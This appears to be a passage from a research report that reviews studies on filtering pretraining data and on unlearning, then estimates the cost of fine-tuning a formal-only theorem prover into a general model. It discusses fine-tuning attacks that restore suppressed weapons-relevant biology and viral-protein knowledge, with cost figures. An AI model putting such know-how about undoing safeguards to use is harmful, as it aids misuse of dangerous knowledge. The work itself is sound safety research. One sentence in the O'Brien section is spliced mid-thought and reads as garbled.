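*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that calls a change made after training a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there, and reports an experiment that supports this. The experiment used circuit breaking, a removal method that trains small add-ons to turn a model's internal activity on unwanted text at right angles to what it was, to suppress knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. When the treated model was then fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text, the protection quickly stopped working. Models whose training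 data had been filtered did not improve on the topic at all after the same fine-tuning. Unrelated articles can't teach a model the details of virology, so the treated model must still have had them.

Other removal methods have the same weakness. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible in its predictions on unwanted topics. In models with 800 million parameters, MaxEnt suppressed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp well, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens per topic mostly reversed the effect. The paper also cites *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), one of the main sources for the view that removal hides knowledge more than it erases it.

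A model's performance right after treatment is a poor guide to how long the effect will last. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that models treated with RMU started out much worse at predicting medical text than filtered models. The RMU models still caught up with the baseline sooner, because their loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

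A partial remedy is to train a new model from random weights to imitate one that has already had a removal treatment, as Lee, Foote and colleagues do in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). The new model learns from the treated model's outputs, which no longer show the unwanted knowledge. According to Rathi and Radford, the result can match a model trained only on harmless data. This fits the research on subliminal learning, where hidden traits passed poorly between models with different starting weights. However, the method requires a second round of pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that it was tested only up to 500 million parameters and 500 steps of fine-tuning.

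Removal can also resist fine-tuning if the developer plans for it before training. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only those weights, which the researchers set to zero at the end. The model then needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up on biology, the same as a strictly filtered model, although training was about 6% less efficient. Roland and colleagues give each topic its own detachable module and report resistance close to that of filtering.

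These methods have an advantage when the labels are poor. Roland and colleagues express a model's ability as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training the baseline needed to reach the model's loss / all of the baseline's training.

A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts text on a topic as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through its training. When half of the training data had no labels, the ratio on the unwanted topics was 0.85 with filtering, which let the unlabelled half through, and 0.60 with modules. Once a module has begun to specialise in a topic, unlabelled text about that topic seems to change mainly that module.

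So when the developer intervenes matters less than where the knowledge ends up in the network. No current method reliably removes knowledge that has spread through the whole network, which is the problem a developer faces when starting with someone else's general model.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest test of filtering, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter passes any document with fewer than two terms from a keyword list, which is over 90% of documents. The strong version drops the rest. A gentler version sends them to a small classifier, which keeps many of them, but it was used only for the last 50 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the baseline on tests of general knowledge.

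Measuring what knowledge the models lacked was harder. The team used a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions, written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a 1,076-question version that never shows the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

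The team then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topic. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with circuit breaking. The 305 million figure is the size of the attack, which later papers sometimes mistake for a measured point at which a filtered model matched the baseline.

Even so, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one fine-tuning attack costs only about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that somebody who can run a hundred fine-tuning steps can run thousands. They think the real obstacle may be getting the text, because the dataset and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce. That would protect only specialised knowledge, since anyone can download the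 ordinary English that a formal-only prover has never seen.

Filtering also leaves a model able to use information supplied in its prompt, which fine-tuning experiments don't reveal. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract because they could still read and use facts they hadn't learned in training. Circuit breaking interfered with this ability, so the two methods work better together than either does alone. No combination of them held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstracts with the questions.

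The team also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the scientific text to include errors, then mixed the results into the training data. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

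A filter that keeps or drops whole documents can lose useful text or leave in some of what it was meant to remove. For example, an article about growing vegetables indoors may mention that sterile conditions reduce the risk of certain infections. Removing that bit of medical information would mean dropping the gardening advice too. If such articles are kept, the small amounts can add up. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

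They therefore filtered individual tokens, with medicine as the unwanted topic and biology as a neighbouring one to keep. They tried two methods:

- With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but never trains to predict them.
- With token removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model doesn't read them either.

Both methods need a label for every token, and the label depends on context, because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. Rathi and Radford got their first labels from the internal activity of an existing language model, where certain patterns correspond to medical subjects. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole collection.

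The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and their performance on subjects outside biology and medicine hardly changed.

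For the fine-tuning test, Rathi and Radford trained the models further on medical research papers and compared them with a model treated with RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters the results were:

| Treatment | Tokens needed to catch up, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Document filtering therefore beat removal after training by much less here than in the Wikipedia experiment, where filtered models needed six or seven times as many fine-tuning tokens as RMU models. Filtering out individual tokens did far better than filtering whole documents, presumably in part because a document filter leaves some medical text in the documents it keeps.

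Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter cutoff can compensate for a poor classifier by removing nearly all of the unwanted text, but it also removes some other text, so models need more training to make up for what they lost on other subjects.

### Suppressing a topic during pretraining

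A filter only withholds text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used some of the withheld text to train the model in the opposite direction. They removed the most medical documents from a collection of educational web pages until a fifth of the tokens were gone. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of these documents. In simplified form, with θ for the model's weights and η for the step size, the two kinds of step are

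- ordinary: θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the loss on permitted text)
- suppression: θ ← θ + c × η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it improves predictions and adding it makes them worse. The number c sets the strength of suppression and was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

The table shows how many millions of tokens from medical papers each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

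| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied document filtering's resistance to fine-tuning by about 20. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU only to a model trained on filtered documents, so the RMU column shows that RMU adds a little to filtering but does not compare removal with filtering.

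It isn't clear why suppression lasts when it takes place during pretraining. Suppressing a topic at the end, as RMU does, leaves the rest of the network as it was. During pretraining, ordinary training steps follow each suppression step, so perhaps the network comes to rely less on medical features. Glarou and Jaggi offer a related explanation, that suppression opposes medical predictions while ordinary training keeps supporting useful ones elsewhere. They tried six more elaborate objectives in small models, and none balanced resistance and general performance better than simply adding the gradient.

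Suppression also worsens performance on biology. In the largest model, filtering alone raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44 compared with an unfiltered model, and adding suppression brought the increase to 0.59. Starting suppression later in training gave more resistance but usually did more damage to biology. One variant, in which the two kinds of step shared the optimiser's running averages, appeared much stronger before fine-tuning, but nearly all of its extra effect vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning. It also did much more damage to biology.

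All of these models eventually caught up. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest model was pretrained on.

### From 0.1 million tokens to 305 million

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, a filtered one-billion-parameter model caught up after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still resisted fine-tuning after hundreds of millions of tokens.

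| | Largest model | Missing topic | Yardstick | After removal alone | After document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | biology | loss on Wikipedia articles | 13 million tokens | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | medicine | loss on medical papers | not tested | 0.10 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | medicine | loss on medical papers | two thirds of the tokens needed after filtering | 1.5 times the tokens needed after RMU |
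| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | biology relevant to weapons | answers to questions | less than a tenth of filtering's resistance | resisted up to 305 million tokens |

The choice of measure is a better explanation than model size, which can't be the main reason because the smallest model in the table needed hundreds of times as many tokens as Glarou and Jaggi's. A model can't learn medicine from 100,000 tokens, about the length of one novel, but it can learn the usual headings, statistical reporting and reference format of medical papers. The baseline had trained on educational web pages and got no fine-tuning on papers, so the filtered model could catch up by getting better at the style of papers while still having much less medical knowledge.

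Shilov and colleagues' experiment didn't allow this shortcut. They used Wikipedia for pretraining, fine-tuning and testing, so the baseline had already learned the style, and the filtered models could catch up only by learning biology. The shortcut also doesn't help on tests of factual questions. If this explanation is right, Rathi and Radford's figure of 1.5 probably understates the advantage of document filtering over RMU, since they also pretrained on web pages and fine-tuned on papers.

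Glarou and Jaggi's results on medical questions show less benefit from suppression than their token counts do. They continued fine-tuning their largest models to 0.08% of the pretraining total, or about 16 million tokens. At that point, the model with suppression still did worse on the questions than the model with document filtering alone, so suppression had some lasting effect. But it did no worse than the model with token removal, even though it had needed nine times as many tokens as that model to catch up on loss.

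The topics also differ in breadth. Medicine comes up in cooking, sport, history and fiction, so a document filter can't remove all of it. Details of dangerous pathogens appear in relatively few documents, so a filter that finds those removes most of the topic. The document filters also varied in strictness, which may partly explain why token removal beat document filtering by a factor of nearly nine in Rathi and Radford's largest model but only about two in Glarou and Jaggi's.

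Despite these differences, filtering resisted fine-tuning for longer than removal did in every experiment that compared the two directly. The size of this advantage is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 1.5 times to more than ten times.

### The case of protein models

The main contrary result from 2026 comes from protein language models, which are trained on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, rather than on human language. They learn to fill in missing amino acids. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

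Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left them about as good on the rest, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance at every size. For the largest model, this took 14 to 24 billion billion operations, which Maiwald and colleagues price at $47 to $79. They conclude that filtering alone is not a durable safeguard.

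The conclusion is about money more than learning. By the rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token, the largest model needed

14 × 10¹⁸ / (6 × 3 billion) ≈ 0.8 billion tokens

at the lower end of the range and 1.3 billion at the upper end. That is more than in any of the experiments on text. Maiwald and colleagues also tested no removal method, so their results don't contradict the finding that filtering outlasts removal. What they challenge is the idea that outlasting removal is good enough. Anyone who can get hold of the missing data can afford to put it back.

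Maiwald and colleagues disagree with Rathi and Radford about scale. Rathi and Radford found that larger models catch up after fine-tuning on fewer tokens as a share of their pretraining total, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grows. Differences in pretraining may partly explain this. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, which makes any fixed amount of fine-tuning a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same 315 billion tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's figures show how much this can matter. With document filtering, their largest model needed slightly fewer fine-tuning tokens than their smallest, but its share was about twelve times smaller, mainly because it had trained on about nine times as much text.

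The studies agree more about filtering's effect before fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and, like the other two teams, found that the gap filtering creates on the missing topic widens as models grow. They suspect that small models improve on any topic mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can do without text on that topic. Larger models have already learned that, so more of their improvement comes from details found only in the missing text.

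### Facts, habits and skills

Filtering seems to work best for facts. A fact such as which mutation appeared in a particular experiment is precise, is found in few documents, and can't be worked out from other documents. A model trained without the few that contain it has no other way to learn it.

Filtering has been less reliable for habits than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data, hoping for better-behaved models. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better either. They suggest that being rude or going along with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text.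 The two teams had proposed that a model needs to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Both explanations could be true, and neither has been tested directly.

A model that lacks a topic may still be able to learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. A model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the baseline, but not many more of the other questions. A model trained with document filtering refused the other questions almost as often as the medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would explain why filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were equally unfamiliar. It also means such a model can't easily learn to discuss one missing subject and refuse another.

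Skills are probably the hardest thing to keep out, because other data can teach them. Roland and colleagues removed Lisp, but their models still trained on code in other programming languages, and much of the skill in one language carries over to another. Their main scores are averages over all four removed topics, so we can't tell from them whether Lisp came back more easily than virology. Roland and colleagues warn that perhaps no method can separate a wanted ability from an unwanted one when the two overlap heavily.

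Maiwald and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in their protein models. In one test, they had models rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then compared the rankings with laboratory results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On viral proteins, the filtered model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.141. After they fine-tuned it on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its score on viral proteins rose to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this fine-tuning and kept a lead of 0.091, so it had learned something from the viral data that it could not learn from the permitted data.

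## How much fine-tuning would turn such a prover into a general model?

The models in the filtering studies had already learned English and many facts about the world, so they only had to learn one missing subject. A formal-only prover has learned neither, so Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 100,000 tokens for medical papers is little help in estimating how much fine-tuning it would need.

Nobody seems to have tested this on an actual prover. The closest experiments train a model on brackets, puzzles or logical derivations and then on English, so most of what follows about provers is inference.

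Turning the prover into a general model should take nearly as much training as starting from scratch, because it has to learn English and every fact about the world from new text. Its formal training may reduce the amount needed, because English, like formal mathematics, requires a model to keep track of nested structures and look back for something mentioned earlier.

There is also a ceiling. Anyone with enough text and computing power can throw away the prover's weights and start again from random ones, so if the aim is only to get a general model,

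fine-tuning needed = full pretraining × (1 − head start),

where the head start is the share of the text that formal training saves. It can't usefully fall below zero.

### Measuring a head start

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured how much training on English helps a model learn Python. They fine-tuned English models on Python, then worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from random weights. They call this amount the effective data transferred. A 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python did as well as a model trained from random weights on roughly 1,000 times as much.

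Across many model sizes and amounts of data, the results fit the formula

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the fine-tuning data (both in characters) and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and positions. For English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Because α is so small, ten times as much fine-tuning data makes the earlier training worth only about 1.5 times as much. Earlier training therefore matters most when there is little to fine-tune on.

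Hernandez and colleagues give no figures for transfer from formal mathematics to English, and transfer in one direction needn't equal transfer in the other. The formula also fits only while fine-tuning data is scarce. When Python data was plentiful, earlier training on English harmed their smallest models, which never caught up with models trained from scratch. They call this ossification, and they didn't test whether better training settings would prevent it.

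A later formula, in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), includes the amount of earlier training. If p is the earlier data and f is the fine-tuning data, then

loss = (A × p^(−a) + G) × f^(−b) + E.

The term with p shrinks as earlier training continues, but G, the "transfer gap", stays the same. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. For a prover, G would include everything about English that can't be learned from proofs, so training on ten times as many theorems might bring the prover hardly any closer to a general model.

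Small amounts of English in the formal data might help more than their size suggests. Before any fine-tuning, Hernandez and colleagues' larger English models were about as good at Python as if 0.3% of their training text had been Python. Mixing in that much real Python increased the effective amount by a factor of 4.5, more than the doubling expected from simple addition. Similarly, a formal library with its comments left in could give a prover a better start in English than those few lines of prose would by themselves.

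### Brackets first, then English

More direct evidence comes from experiments that start with random weights, train briefly on artificial data and then pretrain on ordinary text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used strings of brackets such as `( [ { ] ) }`, where every bracket closes but pairs may cross. After training on 30 million tokens of these strings, a model with a billion parameters needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that a model without this initial training reached after 1.63 billion, a saving of 33%.

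The models seem to have kept using something they learned from the brackets. Hu and colleagues identified the half of a smaller model's attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After the model had learned English, keeping only those heads worked better than keeping a random half. Training on random strings made later learning worse, so not all early training helps.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule. The rule differed in every sequence, so the model had to work it out from the earlier grids. After this training, a model with 3 billion parameters learned from educational web pages 1.6 times as fast, needing about 37% less data. In a test with a smaller model, 164 million tokens of these grids were better preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary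 text. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do all pretraining on synthetic data and then add a limited amount of carefully chosen text. This would be much like turning a formal-only prover into a general model.

*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) uses the artificial data most like a prover's. A program builds derivations from 247 logical rules, and the model learns to write the next step given the premises, the steps so far and the goal. For example, it should derive "Q or P" from G → Q, F → P and "G or F". The program renames the symbols at random so that the model can't rely on particular letters. After 2.5 billion tokens of this, the model is close to a small formal-only prover. It then trains on about 100 billion tokens of English.

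Cheng and colleagues report that the model with the logic reached 80% accuracy on a set of language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens than a model without it, and finished at 87.4%, compared with 77.3%. These figures probably overstate the benefit of the logic. Each version had only one full training run, and the set included only tasks on which at least one of the models with artificial training had reached 80%. It is also unclear how the reduction in tokens at 80% was calculated, since the ordinary model finished below that level. The two models were almost equal at predicting ordinary text, with perplexities of 11.07 and 11.18.

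Early experiments used so little text that the benefit of training on synthetic data first might have faded with longer training. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, using models with up to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of text. Training on brackets first saved at least 21 billion tokens at 3 billion parameters and still helped at 7 billion. An equal number of extra steps on ordinary text made little difference.

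| Study | Artificial data | Parameters | Ordinary text | Text saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 2.1 million tokens of exercises on short sequences | – | 655 million tokens | 45% |
| Hu and colleagues | 30 million tokens of brackets | 1 billion | 1.6 billion tokens | 33% |
| Lee and colleagues | 164 million tokens of changing grids | 3 billion | 98 billion tokens | about 37% |
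| Cheng and colleagues | 2.5 billion tokens of logical derivations | 254 million | about 100 billion tokens | 36 billion tokens, on language tasks |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | brackets | 3 billion | up to 100 billion tokens | at least 21 billion tokens |

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the gains came only from exercises that made a model better at retrieving things from much earlier in a text, such as repeating a list of nouns, and found no consistent sign that the exercises worked by teaching something like grammar. A prover might well have this retrieval skill, because a proof step often needs a hypothesis from far back in the input.

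Someone fine-tuning a prover could also keep only the layers that help and reset the rest. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the attention layers, but Jiang and colleagues found the reverse for English. Their model needed 42% of the usual amount of text when they kept only the MLP layers from its artificial training, compared with 55% when they kept all the layers. An attacker can try both approaches without knowing in advance which works better for provers.

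A real prover trains on formal data for much longer than most of these models. In Hu and colleagues' smaller models, about 30 million tokens of bracket training worked best, and more than that made later learning of English worse. GPT-f had about 600 times that much formal training. Cheng and colleagues' model still benefited after 2.5 billion tokens, so long training on varied derivations may be safer than on brackets, but it isn't known what happens after a hundred billion.

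### An estimate

Suppose that a prover counts as a general model once it is as good as a model of the same size trained from scratch on 20 tokens of ordinary text per parameter, the rule of thumb from the section on formal libraries. With N parameters and a head start h, it needs

20 × N × (1 − h) tokens.

For 7 billion parameters and a head start of one third, this is 20 × 7 billion × 2/3, or about 93 billion tokens.

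*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of about 5,200 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor for training a billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The table uses this figure to convert tokens into dollars, assuming a price of $3 per hour and no cost for the text.

| Parameters | No head start | Head start of one third | Head start of nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 14 billion tokens, $150 | 9.3 billion tokens, $100 | 1.4 billion tokens, $15 |
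| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens, $15,000 | 93 billion tokens, $10,000 | 14 billion tokens, $1,500 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens, $1.5 million | 930 billion tokens, $1 million | 140 billion tokens, $150,000 |

The cost of turning a prover into a general model depends much more on its size than on a plausible head start from its earlier training. A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as many tokens, and each token takes ten times as much compute, so the total cost is a hundred times larger. For a prover the size of the largest GPT-f trained from scratch, cost is almost no barrier, since turning it into a rather poor general model costs about as much as dinner at a good restaurant.

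The target in the table is also modest, since companies often pretrain on tens of trillions of tokens. Matching a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 14 trillion tokens would cost a hundred times the table's figure, or about $1.5 million if training started from scratch.

How the head start changes with model size depends on whether it replaces an amount of text or a percentage of the text the model needs. Hernandez and colleagues' formula treats it as an amount. If formal mathematics transferred to English as well as English transfers to Python, and a token is about four characters, the formula would give a prover with 700 million parameters the equivalent of 0.9 billion tokens, or 7% of what it needs. The share falls to 2.4% at 7 billion parameters and under 1% at 70 billion. These estimates apply the formula far outside the range where it fits, and ossification could make the true figures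 lower.

In the bracket and grid experiments, the earlier training seems to reduce the number of tokens needed later by a percentage rather than a fixed number. Lee and colleagues' speed-up grew from 1.3 times at 1.6 billion parameters to 1.6 times at 3 billion, and it also grew during the longest run. A reduction of a third therefore seems a reasonable guess for language modelling as a whole.

A prover would probably need more fine-tuning than this to learn facts. The strictly filtered model in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment needed about two thirds as much biology text as the filter had removed, even though it could build on everything else it knew. A prover has much less to build on.

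### If the model only forgot

The nine-tenths column is a rough guess for a general model stripped of its world knowledge after training. Shilov and colleagues' model with biology removed by RMU recovered after training on about a tenth of the original amount of biology text. If all world knowledge came back at that rate, a stripped model with 7 billion parameters would need 14 billion tokens, while a formal-only prover would need about 93 billion.

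The stripped model might recover faster still. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on unrelated articles undid circuit breaking, so training the stripped model on text about cooking might restore some of its knowledge of physics. But nobody seems to have removed all world knowledge from a model, and a method that changed so much of the network might do more lasting damage than RMU does.

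It is also unclear what would remain of a general model after its knowledge of the world was stripped out. A reader has to know something about glass to tell that "it" isn't the floor in "the glass fell on the stone floor and it broke". Removing all such facts may leave a model unable to read well, so a stripped model that still reads well has presumably kept many of them. A prover trained only on formal mathematics avoids this problem because it has neither the facts nor the ability to read ordinary language.

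### Who would do the fine-tuning?

An outsider who wants a general model can download one such as Qwen2.5, which has already had more training than the largest entry in the table would provide. Outsiders therefore have no reason to fine-tune the prover into a general model, and its resistance to this protects very little.

If the prover were much better than anything else available, an outsider might want its mathematical skill in a general model, but they wouldn't need to fine-tune the prover to get it. A general model could train on the prover's proofs or call the prover as a tool, much as people have combined AlphaGeometry2 with Gemini, which translates the problems. Fine-tuning the prover on text alone might be the worst option, since it could lose its skill at proofs while it learns English.

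The developer is more likely to cause trouble. Training on ordinary text made GPT-f a better prover, so a developer who wants higher scores has a good reason to add documentation or informal proofs. Formal data is also scarce. *HunyuanProver* (2024) estimates that only about 50,000 Mathlib theorems have usable tactic proofs, and it translated 30 million informal problems to get more data. *Spark-Prover-X1* (2025) also started with a large collection of natural-language problems and trained its own model to translate them. A separate translator keeps the informal text out of the prover's training, but a prover that reads the problems itself would be more convenient.

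Fine-tuning on documentation alone would do little to make a prover general. If each of Mathlib's 296,000 lines of comments had 12 tokens, they would total about 3.6 million, less than 0.03% of the 14 billion in the table's top row. But the versions of GPT-f trained on WebMath or code used 16 billion tokens of it, more than that row requires. A developer who did the same would remove all of the prover's resistance to becoming a general model with one routine training decision. The resulting model would know much more about mathematics papers than about people, but the next round of fine-tuning would start from a model that can already read English.

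A formal-only prover's clearest advantage over a stripped general model is that it cannot read English text in a prompt. A stripped model that still understands language could presumably use facts from a prompt without any fine-tuning, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. AlphaGeometry's vocabulary is too small to represent a newspaper article, and Cheng and colleagues had to reinitialize the parts of their network that represented logical symbols before it could take in English.

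The version of GPT-f trained from random weights could accept English because it used GPT-3's tokens, but the words would be unfamiliar strings to it. It might learn a few patterns from the prompt, since models trained on formal data can pick up unfamiliar rules, as Lee and colleagues' models did with their grids. But it seems very unlikely to learn a language from one prompt, when training takes billions of tokens. Not knowing English offers no protection if someone has already written the facts as formal hypotheses, which a prover can use immediately.

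### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would fine-tune a formal-only prover and a stripped general model on the same ordinary text. The two models would have the same size, architecture and proving skill. Fine-tuning from three more starting points would make the results easier to interpret.

| Starting point | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Formal-only prover | the model in question |
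| General model, trained on proofs and then stripped | the alternative |
| The same general model before stripping | the level that the others have to reach |
| Random weights | the cost of full pretraining |
| The prover with its weights shuffled within each layer | shows whether a head start comes from skill or just from the size of the weights |

Matching the two models' proving skill is difficult because a general model will usually prove more theorems after the same formal training. The researchers could train the formal-only prover for longer, until both models prove the same number of new theorems with the same search. But longer formal training might make English harder to learn, so they would also need a second pair of models with equal formal training. They should use the strongest removal method available, because a weak one would make the prover look better than it is.

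Every model would see the same text in the same order. As in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, each should get the learning rate that lets it catch up fastest, because a real attacker would look for that rate. Each model should also have some runs that keep its vocabulary layers and others that reset them. Some runs should mix proofs into the text, to measure how much fine-tuning it takes to produce a general model that can still prove theorems.

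Loss on fresh text from the same source is the obvious measure, but it averages over everything. Cheng and colleagues' models differed by ten percentage points on language tasks and hardly at all in perplexity. *Physics of Language Models* instead follows scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, throughout training, and counts the tokens saved in reaching a given score. The same method would work here with separate tests for:

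- grammar
- facts about the physical world
- what people believe, want and intend
- the use of new information in a prompt
- theorem proving, to see how much skill survives

A prover will probably learn grammar before other skills. All four versions of Cheng and colleagues' model levelled off on a grammar test after 10 to 25 billion tokens, while other skills kept improving until training ended. The researchers should therefore record when each model has closed a quarter, half and all of the gap with the general model on each test. For safety, when a prover can answer simple questions about people's intentions may matter more than when it matches a general model.

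With a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, one run takes about 104 processor-hours, or $310 at the price assumed above. Four of the five models need fine-tuning, each with four learning rates and three random seeds, so the 48 runs would cost about $15,000. That excludes the cost of building the models and of the extra runs with proofs or reset vocabularies. NanoProof's released code could supply the prover if the general mathematical text were left out of its training. The experiment should then be repeated at two or more larger sizes, because a fixed saving and a proportional one look much the same in a single small model.
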